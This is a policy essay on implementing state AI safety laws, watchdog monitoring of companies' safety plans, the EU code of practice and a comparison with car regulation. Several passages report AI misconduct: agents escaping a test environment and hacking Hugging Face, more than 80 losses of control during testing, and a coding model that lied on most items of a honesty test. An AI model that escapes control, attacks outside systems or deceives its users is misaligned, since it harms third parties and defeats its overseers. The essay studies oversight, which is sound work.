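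State AI laws could also disappear before anyone learns whether they work. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the first version of New York's law a few days later, as the National Law Review noted.

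An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. But the prospect of either can weaken a law still in force, because a company may put off hiring compliance staff and a state may hesitate to build an office it might soon have to close.

Supporters of a single federal law reasonably argue that developers sell the same model across the country, and that three sets of deadlines, forms and definitions add work without necessarily making anyone safer. The states have tried to reduce this problem by copying one another's definitions. California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois's version is broader, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It would let a company follow federal rules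 instead of the state Act, but only if those rules also matched the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits.

A ban on state AI laws without a federal replacement would remove existing duties, going much further than the 1966 auto safety law's limits on state standards. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. He was promoting his own state's law, but the lack of a federal equivalent is a fair objection to overriding it.

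The federal government has a body with relevant expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the department gave the centre its present name, replacing "AI Safety Institute", and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The centre can evaluate a model when the developer cooperates, but the department did not make it a regulator. Its work could still help the states, because SB 53 allows California to accept a federal "guidance document" on incident reporting as well as a law or regulation.

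In September 2026 the White House chose another voluntary arrangement. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord could bring in outside auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them, and it covers companies wherever they operate. But it isn't legally enforceable, so a company that abandons its promises faces no fine.

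SB 53 also relies largely on promises that companies write for themselves, but it lets California's Attorney General enforce them. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Nobody could sue a company for breaking its safety commitments under the White House accord, but California might be able to sue if the company falsely claimed to be keeping them.

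## How prepared AI safety advocates are for implementation

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a small watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk have become good at noticing when a company departs from its published safety plan, but they have much less power to make anyone act on what they find.

### Five abilities to look for

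The test below is based on how the car and product safety laws lost their force. A group passes only if it has acted, not just announced that it would, and whether the action changed anything also matters.

| Ability | Evidence that advocates have it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for rules and guidance | Employees who keep working on a law after it passes | A statement welcoming the law |
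| Technical experts | People who take posts in agencies or help draft official texts | Research that officials might read |
| Monitoring | Comparisons of what companies promised with what they did | A list of promises |
| Budget work | Requests for particular sums or posts | General calls for a strong regulator |
| Legal means | Lawsuits, petitions or complaints that somebody must answer | Accusations in the press |

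Some of these abilities leave more public evidence than others. Watchdogs publish their accusations, but people often lobby for an agency's budget in private meetings with legislators' staff.

### Checking companies against their own plans

The Midas Project's first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated it a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety plan. At that level, the plan required extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not.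 But it conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work that way.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI may well have meant what it later said it meant, but it wrote the rule itself and could have clarified it before the release.

The second accusation came in September and relied on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company had published in May to show how it met its new legal duties. The framework promised that OpenAI would rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have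 violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control.

This accusation looks stronger than the first, because anyone can see that the ratings are missing. OpenAI may still have assigned them privately, which the Attorney General can find out but an outside group cannot. If it did, the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them.

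The Midas Project also watches other companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its findings. In August 2025 xAI adopted a plan that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google promised to run new safety evaluations whenever a model improved materially. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test. The model that Google said Deep Think ran on scored 31.1 per cent. Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had carried out more.

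These are an advocacy group's accounts of its own work, but readers can check much of the detail against documents the companies published. The work also takes few resources. The Center for Auto Safety had to negotiate for NHTSA's files before it could find a gap in the agency's work, while the Midas Project can start with the plans and safety reports of a few companies.

But this kind of monitoring can't catch a company that keeps a weak promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' plans in four areas of risk management, and the median score in each was about 20% or less. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, which SB 53 should now make easier to spot.

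Anthropic's plans show how a company can lower its legal exposure. It had a detailed voluntary policy and endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law. Gallagher writes that the document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. A watchdog could therefore check it regularly without finding a breach.

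### Getting somebody to act

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue. In February his office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Car safety groups could at least petition NHTSA and sue the agency when it missed a deadline. New York will offer a modest substitute for those powers. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the public may report suspected safety incidents to the state's new AI office, which may pass the reports to other authorities.

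California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, grew out of an actual attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

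IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. SB 53 created neither claim. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The state also wants court orders governing OpenAI's conduct, which would probably matter far more to the company.

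The lawsuit suggests that a determined attorney general can act without waiting for better AI laws. Outsiders could have done little alone, because an advocacy group would have had no power to demand the figure of 80 incidents. Even Bonta, who had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI about six weeks earlier, still accuses the company of stonewalling, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

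Advocates cannot count on Bonta's willingness to sue. AI companies and related businesses in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an estimate cited in the Los Angeles Times, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A later attorney general might be more reluctant to upset the companies.

Advocates also need lawyers to defend themselves. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Calvin and the Midas Project. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the company demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said he would gladly have answered if OpenAI had simply asked whether Elon Musk funded it. Serving a subpoena is more legitimate than hiring detectives, as General Motors did to investigate Nader, but answering one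 can take up much of a small organisation's time.

### Experts, staff and budgets

AI safety advocates have an unusual advantage in expertise, because many of the people most worried about the technology helped to develop it. Paul Christiano, whose research organisation spun off the model-testing group METR, became head of AI safety at the federal AI Safety Institute in 2024. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, chaired a working group on the European code of practice. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, set up in 2022, pays for technical specialists to work in government. The French non-profit SaferAI has contributed to the technical standards for the AI Act.

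Getting experts into government is an achievement, but it does not give them control of policy. The Commerce Department renamed Christiano's institute in 2025 and confined it to voluntary work with companies. Joan Claybrook had a similar problem at NHTSA when her superior overruled her on the most important decision of her term.

Many of the most useful government jobs may now be in the states. Horizon began by placing people in Washington, but California, New York and Illinois have the binding laws. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's AI office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026. He joined specialists already working on the law at the state's financial regulator, and more hires were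 due to follow. In offices this small, two or three people who understood how developers test their models could make a large difference.

Such offices make choices that few people notice. New York's office could have accepted less frequent reports on models that companies use internally, but its current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). One employee who follows the office closely is enough for a group to support a decision like this, or to object if officials later relax it.

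Some people are already looking for improvements of this kind. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential reports from AI companies. That could spare each state from working out alone whether an incident was serious. This is still a proposal, so it is evidence of interest in implementation but not of results.

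Work on budgets is the hardest of the five abilities to judge. In October 2024 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade association organised a letter asking Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. More than 60 organisations signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress did not, which left the Commerce Department free to change the institute's purpose the next year. The letter showed that advocates and companies could work together to support an agency, but legal status alone would not have guaranteed the institute funding. In New York, where developers pay for the AI office, advocates could ask for something more specific, such as a minimum number of technical staff.

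### The fight over the European code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of developers of the most capable models only in general terms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that European legislators added the provisions on general-purpose AI late. A code of practice was meant to supply the detail. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it gives them a straightforward way to show that they obey the Act.

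Drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the work, and counts of the people and organisations that took part range from about 1,000 to about 1,400. But the EU AI Act gave AI developers the leading role, with everyone else in support. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

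One main dispute was over which risks every developer of a powerful model would have to assess. The early drafts included threats to fundamental rights. The third draft moved them to a secondary list, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting told the European Commission that the change made basic protections voluntary.

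According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code*, the drafters reasoned that the developer of a general model can't foresee everything other businesses will do with it, so those businesses should answer for uses that violate people's rights. That reasoning makes sense for an employer who uses a model to discriminate against job applicants. It is much less convincing for images of child abuse, because the model itself generates them and its developer can train it not to.

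Companies wanted a lighter code. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on, as Agence Europe reported in *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. These critics had their own stake in the outcome, but members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they said that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant changes to it.

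The final text gave each side part of what it wanted. Companies must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Fundamental rights stayed off that list, although companies must consider them when they look for other systemic risks. The drafters also cut detail about what a company's risk assessment should contain and relied more on general principles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The members of Parliament alleged that the last changes had removed some provisions on public transparency.

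The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was also dissatisfied, saying the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). By early 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. The drafters had a practical reason to compromise, because signing was voluntary and a stricter code might have driven more companies away. But a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, so the drafters did not need to get every developer to sign.

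Advocates for children and civil rights lost more than those focused on catastrophe, whose main concerns stayed on the compulsory list. OpenAI later used the list's four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with both the European code and California's SB 53 in mind. The Midas Project's September complaint about loss of control relied on that framework. California's Attorney General might therefore be able to enforce a promise based on a category that negotiators kept in the voluntary European code.

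Taking part in the drafting also had limits. Advocates could comment on three drafts, but the companies reportedly saw the full final text when members of Parliament had not. Having a thousand participants helped little at that stage unless some of them could see what was changing.

### Better enforcement or stronger laws

Some advocates would rather spend their limited time on legislation, and the current laws give them good reason. Gallagher argues that audits can't make up for hollow standards, and doubts that a $1 million fine would deter OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control also support the case for new law. California requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report most of those incidents under that heading.

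New York legislators are trying to strengthen their AI safety law before it takes effect. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would fine companies by the day. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million under the current law. The bill would also require annual outside safety audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings.

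Such bills are hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that reflect what companies already do have become law. Advocates who put nearly all their resources into the next bill could easily end up with a weakened law, as they did in New York.

Work on the existing laws can also produce evidence for stronger ones. Congress required free repairs of car defects only after eight years' experience with the weaker 1966 law. Advocates could similarly use the missing risk ratings and the February dispute over "ambiguous" wording to show legislators specific gaps in AI law. For example, nobody can settle what a company's plan means before the company releases a model. Monitoring is inexpensive, so advocates could do it without giving up much lobbying.

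Others doubt that government agencies can keep up with AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to choose the best standards. OpenAI's three releases between June and September 2026 support his view. If a regulator took a year to write a test for one model, the company might have replaced it several times by then.

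But speed is also a reason to give agencies more authority, since they can usually revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an alternative. The government would decide what results it wanted, then license and supervise competing private bodies that would work out how to achieve them. This could bring in expertise that states lack. If AI companies could choose between those bodies, however, the government would have to stop them from picking the most lenient one.

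Critics of strict enforcement worry that it will hinder useful development. OpenAI's leaders argue that AI will be safer if many people can use it and build defences, so a rule that delayed a release could also delay some protection. Safety requirements can do harm, as early airbags did to children, so regulators should take this objection seriously. It carries more weight in Europe than in the American states, where the rules currently impose only a light burden.

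### How far the comparison with cars holds

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws, the Los Angeles Times reports. They wrote that the goal "wasn’t to stop people from driving". Car makers also preferred to talk about roads and drivers before 1966. Nader wanted to change the car itself, and the closest equivalent for AI would be requirements for the model.

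One political difference is that General Motors tried to discredit Nader, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Company support makes a law easier to pass, but car makers also accepted the first seat belt standard, and began their long fight only when the government asked for airbags. Anthropic has called for stricter rules, but no American state has yet demanded anything comparable to airbags from an AI company.

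Another difference is that most American AI duties don't depend on a technical standard, so nobody can delay them for ten years by arguing about a test dummy. But the same problem can arise in court. To prove that OpenAI broke its plan in February, the state might have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods, and OpenAI says no definitive test for this exists. Car makers defeated the first airbag deadline with a similar argument about measurement. The argument should be weaker for AI companies because they wrote the plans themselves, but a judge might still hesitate to fine a company over something nobody can measure reliably.

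The comparison between cars and AI is weakest on recalls. NHTSA can order a recall after a part has failed in a number of cars, before most owners have been harmed. The first serious failure of a very capable AI model might kill thousands of people. A company could switch off a model on its own servers, but it could not recover stolen copies. NHTSA gradually moved from preventing hazards to correcting them afterwards, and if AI failures could be this severe, the same shift would be more worrying for AI than it was for cars.

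However, not every AI failure will be a catastrophe. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and its agents had escaped its control many other times without killing anyone. Regulators could learn from such incidents what goes wrong while there is still time to fix it, as they did from ordinary car crashes, but only if companies report the incidents to officials who understand them.

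Congress could regulate cars at the point of sale because a new car seldom endangers the public until it leaves the factory. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, before there was any product to recall, and at least one of the models involved was not available to the public. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Of the duties in the state laws, confidential reporting on internal use is the most likely to reveal this kind of danger in time, but advocates can't read the reports.
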